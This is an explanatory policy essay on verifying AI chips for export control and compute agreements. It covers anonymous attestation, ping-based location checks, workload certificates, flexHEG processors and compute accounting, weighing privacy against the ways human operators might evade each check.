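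A zero-knowledge proof can hide even more. This is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could prove that a chip's signed measurement *m* is one of the approved values,

*m* ∈ {*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₖ},

without revealing which one. An attacker who obtained the proof would then not learn which firmware version the chip runs. The regulator wouldn't know either, so if researchers found a flaw in version *r*₃, it would have to ask every operator for a new proof against a shorter list.

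Proofs about short lists of hashes need not take much computation, but Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that proving which model produced an output slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. A zero-knowledge proof about attestation also inherits the weaknesses of the attestation. If an attacker has stolen the chip's key and signed a false measurement, the operator can prove in zero knowledge that the false measurement is on the list.

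### Proving membership without a name

A proof can also hide the chip's identity, most simply with a pseudonymous key. The chip shows its permanent certificate to an intermediary, which certifies a new key that has no visible connection to that certificate. The chip uses the new key with everyone else. This requires no unusual mathematics, but the intermediary can connect every pseudonym to a chip, and so can anyone who steals its records or forces it to hand them over. If chips change keys often, the intermediary must also be available all the time.

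Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, removed the need to trust the intermediary with this information. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, adopted their scheme for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers. The scheme lets a TPM prove that it belongs to a group of genuine devices without showing which member it is. Applied to GPUs, it would work like this:

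1. The chip generates a secret number *f*. It proves its permanent identity to an issuer, probably the manufacturer, which signs *f* without seeing it. The chip now has a credential.
2. To attest, the chip signs its measurements and the nonce using *f*. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid credential for *f*, and disguises the credential differently each time.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the issuer's public key, which is the same for every chip in the group.

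Even the issuer can't tell which chip made a signature. In an ordinary group signature scheme, a designated authority can "open" a signature and identify the signer, but Brickell and colleagues left this feature out.

Each signature also contains a number

*N* = ζ^*f*,

calculated in a mathematical group where finding *f* from *N* and ζ is impractical. If the chip picks a new ζ at random each time, *N* changes too, and nobody can link two signatures to the same chip. Alternatively, the chip and the verifier can agree to derive ζ from a fixed name. The chip then produces the same *N* whenever it uses that name, so *N* works as a pseudonym.

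This allows a regulator to count chips without identifying them. It could set the name to "Chip regulator, 5 December 2026" and ask the whole fleet for reports. If it received valid signatures with 10,000 different values of *N*, it would know that 10,000 different chips had answered, provided that the issuer gives each chip only one credential. The next day's name would produce new pseudonyms that nobody could match to the old ones. If the regulator kept the same name for a year, it could link each chip's reports throughout that year.

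Anonymous attestation has been used widely, though cryptographers have had to repair it more than once. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen found and fixed a privacy flaw in the original scheme that an attacker could exploit just by listening. In *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited*, Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2016) reported that millions of chips implemented the technique, but also found errors in the security proofs of several later versions. NVIDIA's service instead uses certificates that identify each GPU. Switching to anonymous attestation would require at least new firmware and someone to issue the credentials.

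The scheme would also hide less in a data center than on a personal computer. If 10,000 anonymous reports arrive from a cloud company's network, the recipient knows whose chips they are. The scheme would then mainly hide each chip's history, such as when it moved between sites or who owned it before. If the manufacturer made a separate group for a model sold in only one country, membership of the group would reveal where the chip was first sold.

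### Tracing and revocation

Export control needs that history. With anonymous attestation, the 2,400 smuggled chips in the CNAS case could have proved from China that they were genuine, and nobody could have matched their signatures to the sale in Malaysia. A regulator can count chips that attest anonymously, but it needs some way of recognizing a particular chip to trace it.

Gloria Z suggests that regulators may not have to choose between privacy and verifiability, because they could check that an AI service applies the required safeguards without reading its users' conversations. The argument is persuasive for the content of a workload, which a regulator often doesn't need. It doesn't extend to tracing, where the regulator wants the identity that anonymity hides. Brickell, Chen and Li (2008), in *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation*, call the relevant property "user-controlled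 anonymity", but an export authority would not want a smuggler to decide whether to remain anonymous.

Anonymity also makes it harder to revoke a chip's credential. With ordinary certificates, the manufacturer publishes a list of those it has withdrawn. Under the 2004 scheme, a verifier can reject a chip whose secret has become public. For each leaked secret *f*′ on a list, it calculates ζ^*f*′ and compares the result with the *N* in the signature. An attacker who extracts a key and keeps it private can stay off the list, although thousands of reports under one pseudonym in a day would look suspicious. A smuggled chip also stays off the list, because its secret is still safe inside the chip and nobody knows what number to add.

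One remedy is to make credentials expire. Each chip would have to show its permanent identity to the issuer again every three months, say, and the issuer could refuse any chip reported as stolen or smuggled. A refused chip would keep running but could no longer prove that it was genuine. It might keep that ability for up to three months after being reported, until its current credential expired. The issuer would also see each chip's network address at every renewal, which would give it a rough record of where the chips are.

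A later variant, which Intel used in its SGX protected environments, can revoke a chip that nobody has identified. An authority lists a suspicious signature, with its values ζ′ and *N*′, and each chip must then prove in zero knowledge that its own secret did not produce it, or in other words that

ζ′^*f* ≠ *N*′.

Only the chip that made the listed signature cannot give this proof. But every chip must give a separate proof for each entry, so a long list slows down attestation for everyone. To list a signature, the authority also needs some other reason to connect it with smuggling.

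Governments could instead bring back the power to open signatures, perhaps dividing the key among several of them so that none could use it alone. They could then trace a suspect chip and leave the others anonymous. But anyone who assembled the whole key could trace every chip, even from signatures collected years earlier.

For export control, it seems simpler to give the authority a permanent identifier and a pass-or-fail result, and to withhold the telemetry. The identifier discloses the size and movements of the operator's fleet, but nothing about what the tenants compute. Tenants usually need to know only that the chips they rent are genuine, so the same chip could use an anonymous credential with tenants and an identified key with the authority.

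## Can a chip prove where it is without reporting what it computes?

Attestation can show which chip is answering, but not its location. Timing the answer can show roughly where the chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers a server in Tokyo within a few milliseconds must be fairly near Tokyo.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes how export authorities could use this technique. It is known as delay-based or ping-based location verification. A ping is a short message sent to measure how long the reply takes.

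### Timing a signed reply

The method needs servers at known places, called landmarks. A single check has four steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a fresh nonce and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops its clock when the signature arrives, then checks the signature against the chip's certificate.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

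Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2, where *v* = 200 km per millisecond.

A round trip of 5 ms therefore puts the chip within 500 km of the landmark.

The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature, and each millisecond of processing adds 100 km to the distance limit. If signing took 2 of the 5 ms, the chip is within 300 km. But the landmark's operator can't safely subtract those 2 ms without knowing that no chip could sign faster, because an owner could put a faster chip farther away and still reply in the same time. A location check therefore needs a very short signed message. If a chip took 200 ms to gather and sign a full attestation report, the limit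 would be 20,000 km, half the Earth's circumference, so the check couldn't rule out any location.

Congestion and busy machines can lengthen a round trip but not shorten it, so the shortest of several readings is the most informative. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a later, unsigned paper with the same title as the IAPS one, suggests that each landmark typically take 20 readings and keep the shortest.

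### Why delay can't make a chip look nearer

An owner can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies or routing them through another continent. To make it look nearer, the chip would have to send its signed reply before the nonce arrived, and nobody can sign a nonce they haven't seen. Putting a second computer next to the landmark doesn't help, because without the key it would have to forward the nonce to the real chip and wait for the signature.

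The argument fails if the key can leave the chip, because an owner who extracted it could run the chip in Shanghai and answer location checks from a laptop in Tokyo. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

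The server itself poses a similar risk. Most GPUs can't carry out the exchange alone, so an ordinary processor (CPU) handles it for them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which lists no author, warns that the CPU must be able only to relay the GPU's signed messages, not produce them, because otherwise a CPU in Singapore could respond in place of a GPU in China.

IAPS works through two cases using real network timings. In the first, a Japanese company installs a chip in central Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A message takes 4.665 ms one way, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, an area that includes part of North Korea but none of China. In the second, the company has resold the chip to a firm in Shanghai. The one-way time is 24.24 ms, which puts the chip within 4,848 km, a range that includes much of China. The regulator can't rule China out and so has a reason to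 investigate, but the reading doesn't prove that the chip is there, because a chip in Tokyo with a very slow connection could produce the same result.

IAPS worries that a smuggler could rent "dark fiber", spare optical cable that avoids the detours and queues of the public internet. This would shorten the reply time, but the distance limit calculated from it still couldn't fall below the chip's true distance. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so even a perfectly straight cable between them would give a limit of about 1,360 km, and the circle would still include Shanghai.

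Dark fiber is a greater risk if the verifier converts signal time to distance more tightly. The scheme in the unsigned paper first has landmarks ping one another to measure how far signals usually travel in a given time, then sets a curve above about 95% of those readings. Because the curve allows for ordinary detours, it gives smaller circles, but a chip on an unusually direct cable could look nearer than it is.

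Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals faster than fiber, so a chip using them could be farther away than even the basic limit allows. A verifier could guard against this by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. But the limit for the honest chip in Tokyo would then rise from 933 km to 1,400 km, which is far enough to include Shanghai. IAPS thinks this rule could fail honest chips more than half the time, based on some experiments with real ping times.

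### How closely it can place a chip

Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. If two landmarks 600 km apart each get a reply in 4 ms, the chip is within 400 km of both, in a lens-shaped area about 200 km wide and 530 km long. This is about a seventh of the area of either circle. A third landmark off to one side would shrink the area further.

The published accuracy figures are for different conditions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives a best-case accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). FAI's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill of that name, gives a median of about 60 miles (roughly 100 km). This fits the unsigned paper, which cites research that achieved accuracy of around 100 km using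 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

Locating a chip to within 20 miles requires less than a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay in the round trip, which is demanding. Even then, a regulator couldn't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart, so it might not notice if an operator sold its chips to a nearby company.

FAI considers the 60-mile figure good enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That seems right for Australia, but less so for Gdansk, Poland, only about 100 km (60 miles) from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. Internet routes can also be very indirect. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, about nine times the distance. *AI compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also identifies frequent false positives as a problem. The unsigned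 paper proposes flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

Showing that a chip is outside China is easier than finding out where it is. One quick reply to a landmark far enough from the border shows that the chip is outside, and added delay can only make it fail the test. A system that tries to pinpoint the chip may also treat slow replies as evidence that it is far from a landmark, so an owner can shift the estimate by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues in which attackers moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

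The simplest way for a smuggler to defeat the check is to leave it unanswered. As with attestation, the regulator needs a list of the chips that should respond and a rule for how long they may go without responding. The unsigned paper also proposes requiring owners to report when they resell or decommission chips, which would explain some of the missing responses.

**The location of a chip doesn't reveal who is using it.** A GPU can stay in an approved data center in Singapore and pass every check while a customer in Beijing rents it over the internet. The unsigned paper leaves this case outside its scope. A regulator would need a different tool, such as a rule requiring cloud companies to verify customers' identities. Ansari rates such rules as near-term but notes that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several others.

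### Trials on NVIDIA chips

Supporters and opponents of a legal requirement disagree about whether the method is ready. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, reports that working prototypes exist on NVIDIA's H100. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls that NVIDIA privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

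The prototypes make it hard to argue that the basic exchange, at least, is infeasible. Critics can more fairly say that it is untested, because a prototype that works in a cooperative data center may not withstand an owner who controls the network.

NVIDIA has also built its own location function. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes optional software that uses the GPU's confidential-computing features and measures the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, without satellite positioning. The software became part of Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA now requires smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service estimates where GPUs are from the delay, data on their health, integrity and inventory, and other technical measurements.

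The security of this design depends partly on whose clock it uses. If the agent on the customer's machine does the timing, the customer could alter the result, just as they could alter the telemetry. If NVIDIA's server instead times a reply signed by the GPU, the customer can't shorten the measured delay. IAPS notes that a scheme can rely on the landmarks' clocks alone.

Setting an upper limit on a GPU's distance requires none of Fleet Intelligence's telemetry, although data on power draw and memory use might help NVIDIA notice that a machine has changed.

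The landmarks themselves would be cheap. IAPS estimates that several dozen at most would be enough to check that chips are outside restricted countries, at $1,500 to $3,000 each to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, though it calls these figures extremely tentative. At the top of those ranges, forty landmarks would cost $120,000 to set up and $260,000 a year to run. The American accuracy result used 450 landmarks, which suggests that locating chips more precisely would cost several times as much.

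### Other ways to check

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a CSET study he co-wrote. The study compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network or ping. CSET concluded that only physical inspections and ping-based checks are currently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET still recommends adding a small number of inspections, and Feldgoise acknowledges that ping-based checks have serious limitations.

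| Method | Main weaknesses | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | Slow routes, nearby borders, no use offline | The chip's identity, network address and rough area, and when it was online |
| Satellite positioning | Forged signals, poor reception indoors | Position to within about 3 to 100 meters, often enough to identify the building |
| Network address | Proxies and VPNs, which substitute another address | The internet provider, and often the city and the operator |
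| On-site inspection | Cost; valid only for the day of the visit | The exact site, the number of chips and anything else the inspector sees |
| Company declaration | The company can lie | Only what the company writes down |

Satellite positioning is the most precise of the remote methods but one of the easiest to fool. IAPS cites researchers who forged GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Europe's Galileo satellites now offer authenticated signals, and the unsigned paper suggests using them near borders, where timing is least reliable. The data center would have to install antennas. Authentication shows only that a signal came from the satellite, so an owner might still record it in one place and replay it in another.

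A company's declaration discloses the least information and is also the weakest proof. An authority can still use it as the list to check everything else against, and it may be easier to prosecute a company for a false declaration than for a missing chip.

#### Sites without internet access

Some data centers are "air-gapped", or kept off the internet for security, so their chips can't answer a distant landmark. An official could bring in a nonce on a memory stick and take the signature away, but the delay would be hours, which is too long to show how far away the chip is.

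The practical alternative is a visit. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* points out that the bill would allow periodic on-site audits, partly to accommodate such sites. An inspector wouldn't have to examine every chip. If 100 of a site's 5,000 registered GPUs were missing and the inspector asked to see 150 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing would be

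1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

The inspector could also connect a laptop to each of the 150 and have it sign a nonce. This would catch an operator who had filled the empty racks with borrowed GPUs and put false serial numbers on them. The check would require copies of the manufacturer's certificates but no outside connection.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that an operator with enough warning can move hardware before the inspector arrives. Signatures would help, because borrowed GPUs would have the wrong keys, but they wouldn't stop an operator from bringing the missing chips back for the audit. Visits at short notice would make that much harder. In the Malaysian case, the smuggler kept the chips in place until inspectors had seen them, so a second visit would have been more useful than a thorough first one.

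### Is a location check surveillance?

The claim that a timed reply carries no workload data is correct for the message itself. The landmark chooses the nonce, and the signature depends on the nonce and the key, neither of which depends on the tenant's job. The response time could reveal a little about activity if a busy machine answered more slowly. The landmark could remove most of that information by keeping only the shortest of 20 readings.

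The claim doesn't settle the objection, though, because a record of where someone's property is can be sensitive even if it doesn't show how they use it. A year of frequent pings would add approximate locations to the fleet history that attestation records can already reveal. Besides catching smugglers, IAPS lists detecting large clusters and noticing relocated chips as possible uses of location verification. It also considers chips that stop working when they can't verify their location, which would make the check a form of remote disablement.

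IAPS argues that the mechanisms "would not allow any kind of invasive, unilateral monitoring", because they let owners make claims about their own chips. That describes a voluntary system well, but an owner who would lose access to new chips by refusing has much less choice. This is true even if, as CAIS Action Fund emphasizes, companies, not the government, prove where the chips are.

For an ordinary cloud company, verifying location seems to add little intrusion. Its customers often know which region their machines are in, and a location accurate to 20 to 60 miles reveals little more. A foreign government running a secret cluster has more to lose, even if the chips report nothing about their workloads, because it may want to hide the cluster's existence and rough location.

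A location check can be designed to reveal less about a chip's owner. An export authority needs to know only whether the chip is in a permitted country, so the operator of the landmarks, the servers used to measure the chip's distance, could send the authority a yes or no and delete the distances. Smuggling a rack of GPUs abroad and installing it usually takes days at least, so a weekly check would catch most diversions without creating a minute-by-minute record. The landmark operator would still see the chip's network address and the time of each reply, so the authority and the chip's owner could choose an operator they both trust.

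## Can a chip prove how it was used without showing the workload?

A chip can sign its firmware hashes or answer a ping without inspecting the tenant's workload. Proving how someone used the chip is harder, because the evidence is in the workload. To confirm that a training run stayed under a legal limit, or that a developer ran a safety test before release, a regulator usually needs a program or person to examine the code, data or weights and report a conclusion.

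*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible claims about how a chip was used into three groups: how much computing a job used, what type of job it was, and detailed properties such as what a dataset contained. The paper reports on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers.

Negative claims are harder to prove than positive ones. A developer needs only one accurate certificate to prove that it ran a safety test, but to prove that it did *not* train a forbidden model, it has to account for nearly everything its chips did.

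### Certificates from a protected checker

A workload certificate is a signed statement about a property of a job that leaves out the job's content. It relies on a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected area that confidential computing creates. The owner and the regulator agree on a checking program, which runs inside the protected area with full access to the job, and only its conclusion comes out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines a procedure that works roughly like this:

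1. When the machines start, secure boot allows only approved system software, including the checking program.
2. The developer loads the job with a declaration of whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the weights, training data and users' data will be.
3. The program compares the declaration with what the job does. Chips that are training a model repeatedly combine their results to update its weights, for instance, so the data declared as weights should show that pattern.
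4. The program checks the property in question, perhaps by running a safety test on the finished model.
5. The hardware signs the conclusion.

The comparison in step 3 is the hardest part. The file leaving the cluster at the end may not be the only trained model, because a developer could hide a second model's weights inside innocent-looking output. The training data may not all have come from outside either, since the job can generate its own. The program therefore has to track data inside the cluster, and nobody has yet worked out how to do this reliably when the developer is trying to disguise that data.

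In the notation used for attestation, a certificate might be

*W* = Sign(*sk*, *n* ‖ H(*P*) ‖ *c* ‖ result), where *c* = H(*r* ‖ *M*).

Here *n* is the regulator's nonce, *P* is the checking program, *M* is the model and *r* is a random number that the owner keeps secret. H(*P*) identifies the checking program, and *c* ties the result to one model without identifying it. If the owner later releases a model, the owner can prove inside another protected environment that this model gives the same *c*. Because *r* is secret, outsiders can't identify the model by hashing models they already have and looking for a match.

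This is partly possible today. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on using keys inside the processor and GPU to sign a record of the software and data that go into a training run. An auditor can check the full logs against the signatures. This is good evidence of how the developer trained the model, but the auditor sees everything in the logs. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a more private arrangement in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, running safety evaluations in protected environments.

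A certificate covers only the job that the developer submitted for checking. The developer could run another job without the checking program, or delete an unwelcome certificate. Each chip could track its certificates with a counter that nobody can reset, which would reveal deletions. Each certificate could also record the chip-hours its job used, so that a regulator could add them up and compare the total with the hours available.

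### A second processor beside the chip

Workload certificates depend on AI chips and their host processors to report on themselves, and the designs of these chips are complicated, partly secret and meant mainly for speed. FlexHEG, the 2025 proposal for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, would instead leave the checking to the guarantee processor, the smaller processor sealed in with the AI chip. The guarantee processor's design could be public, so that each side could look for back doors.

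For the most demanding claims, Petrie and Aarne propose putting the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions enter the AI chip. They call this an interlock. The guarantee processor can then observe what goes in and out without relying on the chip's own records. To establish how much computing went into a model that many chips trained together, the processors would cooperate as follows:

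1. They exchange keys and encrypt the traffic between them, so each one knows which others it is communicating with.
2. Each processor counts the operations that its own chip performs.
3. When a chip sends data to another, its processor attaches a log of all the chips that contributed and how many operations each had performed.
4. The receiving processor merges this log with its own, keeping the highest count for each chip.
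5. When the finished weights leave the cluster, a processor adds up the counts and signs a claim such as "this model took less than 10²⁵ operations to train".

The total is

*N* = *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ,

where *n*ᵢ is the highest count recorded for chip *i*. Keeping a separate count for each chip avoids counting work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add B's figure of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, little compared with the data that the chips exchange anyway.

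The regulator sees only the signed claim, which contains neither the exact total nor the number of chips.

A developer might try to avoid the limit by training a model partway, then bringing it into a new run disguised as training data, which would restart the count from zero. An auditor could prevent this by inspecting outside data and signing its hash. Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash had been registered months earlier. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations and outside data had to be three months old, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ by chaining runs. The delay would also inconvenience honest developers who wanted to train on recent data.

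The processor's position affects which data it can read and how much work it has to do. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic between an H100 and its memory, about 3,000 gigabytes a second, would take the equivalent of about 11% of the chip's computing power. The figure is about 3% for the 900 gigabytes a second it exchanges with neighboring GPUs, and about 0.5% for the 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. The network connection is therefore the easiest place to start, and a modified network card might fit into existing servers. But a processor there would miss the data that GPUs in the same server send one another, unless it could also read their memory.

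Seeing the traffic doesn't prove that the chip did the declared calculation, so the guarantee processor could recompute randomly chosen pieces and compare the answers. It could be much slower than the AI chip. With about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, it could double-check one of that GPU's 192 computing units.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a developer could get around the limit by training several networks separately, each below it, and then combining them into a larger system. It also points out that a chip used to search for software vulnerabilities cannot detect whether its user plans to repair or exploit them.

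### Accounting for the chip-hours

Compute accounting could work with chips that have no special features, because most of the checking happens off the chip. O'Gara and colleagues use the term for signed measurements of how much computing a job used, while Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use it for something closer to auditing a company's books. The owner declares what its chips did, inspectors verify as many of the declared jobs as they can, and the owner then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

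Inspectors can verify a training run by repeating parts of it. During training, developers routinely save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. The inspectors pick pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random, run the declared code on the declared data starting from the earlier checkpoint, and check whether the result matches the later one. The match only has to be approximate, because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next.

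Suppose that a month-long run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints and the developer has invented 5% of them. If the inspectors repeat 60 segments, their chance of choosing at least one false segment is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

They would repeat 6% of the work, so for a run on 10,000 chips they would need about 600 similar chips for a month.

The re-run takes place in a data center that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an arrangement in which the inspectors provide and guard the computers, so the owner can't alter the results. The owner controls what leaves the building, including storage devices that staff might carry out and perhaps radio signals. This is a lot to ask of rival governments. Scher and Thiergart note that in some futures a state might consider its models and code as sensitive as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

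#### A 10,000-chip example

Take a data center with 10,000 chips that run continuously for 30 days. The available time is

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, the total is

7.2 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

If inspectors verify jobs covering 95% of the hours, the other 360,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is what 500 chips could do running in secret all month. Reaching 10²⁶ operations, the old US reporting threshold, would take about 16 years at that rate. The owner could reasonably say that the unverified hours are too few for a training run of that size.

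The same 5% would be far more worrying in a larger fleet:

| Chips | Operations in 30 days | Unexplained if 95% verified | Unexplained if 99% verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |

An operator with a million chips could exceed 10²⁶ operations in two months using only the unexplained 5% of chip time, if it could pool those hours into one job. To keep a whole year's unexplained computing below 10²⁶ operations, it would have to account for more than 99% of its chips' time.

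#### How fast was the declared job?

These figures assume that the inspectors know how many hours each job needed. They can work out a declared job's operations from its code and the size of the model, but converting operations into hours requires knowing the chips' utilization, the fraction of their maximum speed that the job achieved:

hours explained = declared operations / (maximum operations per hour × utilization).

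Utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. About 50% is common in training.

Suppose that inspectors assume 40% utilization, but the developer has reached 50%. The developer can finish the declared work in 5.76 million chip-hours and use the remaining 1.44 million for about 2.6 × 10²⁴ other operations, five times as many as in the unverified 5%. If inspectors guard against this by assuming 50%, an honest developer who achieves only 40% will appear to be hiding a fifth of its chip-hours. Uncertainty about utilization could therefore matter more than the share of jobs that inspectors verify.

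Power meters could help, but they don't measure useful operations directly. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the earlier result from memory, so they use power on work that adds nothing to the declared total. Inspectors could also run the declared job on their own chips and compare its pattern of power use with readings from the data center. An unexpected improvement in efficiency might then change the pattern.

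Signed counts from the chips would avoid much of this guesswork. With flexHEG, for example, the guarantee processors could attest to the hours each job used and the hours the chips were idle.

### Jobs with false labels

A developer's most obvious lie would be about what a job is for. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer claiming that 80% of a data center is answering users' questions and 20% is training models, when the whole data center is working on a single training run. Power draw and network traffic might reveal this, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that most such methods would work against a determined government, which could make training resemble inference by accepting a 20% slowdown. O'Gara and colleagues add that developers could insert irrelevant calculations, or divide a job among several data centers so that no inspector sees all of it.

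Inspectors can make it harder to mislabel a job by re-running part of it, but developers could still write code to deceive them. For example, a program labelled as training a model could instead copy finished weights hidden in its training data. The re-run would copy the same weights, so the results would match.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring training code to have a fixed structure:

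*g*ᵢ = ∇*L*(*f*(*X*ᵢ; *w*ᵢ)),

*w*ᵢ₊₁ = *w*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ).

At step *i*, the model *f*, with weights *w*ᵢ, processes a batch of data *X*ᵢ, and *L* measures its error. The gradient *g*ᵢ shows how the error would change with each weight, and a short rule *u* uses the gradients to adjust the weights. If inspectors calculate the gradients with their own software, the program can't overwrite the weights directly, although a developer might find a way to hide an overwrite inside *f* or *L*.

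A developer could also join the records of two different training runs and present them as one. Every segment would be genuine except the one at the join, and inspectors who repeated 60 of 1,000 segments would have only a 6% chance of including that one. In this case it is better to check every segment with a test that takes little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

Many other tricks depend on arranging the training data, and inspectors can block them by requiring a random order that they can check. This works less well for reinforcement learning, in which the model often generates new data during training, so there is no complete dataset to shuffle. Few experiments have tested how well these defenses work.

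A developer could overstate its declared work by reporting the same job twice but running it once, then use the spare hours in secret. To catch this, inspectors would have to look for nearly identical jobs. They would also need ways to check non-AI work, since a developer might falsely claim to be simulating the weather. An AI company that reported spending $1 billion on weather simulation would attract suspicion, but a smaller claim might not.

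#### Limiting the network instead

An alternative that Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising requires no access to the code. The operator divides its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A pod can still answer users' questions over the slow connection because text takes up little data, but training a large model across many pods would normally involve exchanging far more data than the connection can carry. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by examining the network equipment and installing cameras.

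This proves only that the chips could not have taken part in a large training run, but that may be all the regulator wants to know. It also protects privacy better than any method that inspects the job. However, the limits could hamper services that handle images or video, and they would become less effective as developers got better at training over slow connections.

### How close the methods are to use

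The published estimates differ mainly because they concern different versions and different adversaries.

| Method | Judgement | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates from existing protected environments | Relatively quick to deploy, and perhaps secure enough for domestic regulation (Petrie and Aarne) | A sophisticated owner with physical access could probably defeat the protection |
| flexHEG added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) | Requires new secure hardware and access to the chips |
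| flexHEG built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development (Petrie and Aarne) | Slow design cycles, and older chips that remain useful |
| Accounting with partial re-runs | Needs substantial research first (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*) | Deceptive code, uncertain utilization and the lack of a data center that both sides trust |

O'Gara and colleagues list unanswered questions instead of giving dates. One is how to extend protected environments from a few GPUs to the thousands used in a large training run. Another is how to verify a dataset when only some of the GPUs receive it directly and the rest work on intermediate results.

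The estimate of under two years dates from November 2024 and runs from when the work is funded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and forecasts another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general. These are small sums for designing secure hardware. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers then being planned. That now looks unlikely, since Ansari still classed proofs about workloads as R&D in April 2026.

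*Verifying International Agreements on AI* found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle it identified, though most still need to be built and tested. It describes whistleblower programs and staff interviews as the easiest methods to introduce quickly, because they need little new technology. Such programs could also expose an attempt to deceive the technical checks, because such an attempt would probably involve several employees.

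### What the answer gives away

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information about the workload. If a regulator knows that training a model took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and can repeatedly ask whether the total was below a number it chooses, ten answers will narrow the total to within half a percent. Proving that the total was "less than 10²⁵" therefore hides the exact figure only if the regulator can't keep changing the limit.

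Restricting the number of answers protects large secrets much better than small ones. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10¹² bits. A malicious checking program that leaked one bit per certificate, at 1,000 certificates a day, would need more than four million years to copy the whole model. But seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find the number of layers in a model that has at most 128. The owner therefore needs to know both which questions the program can ask and how many answers it can send.

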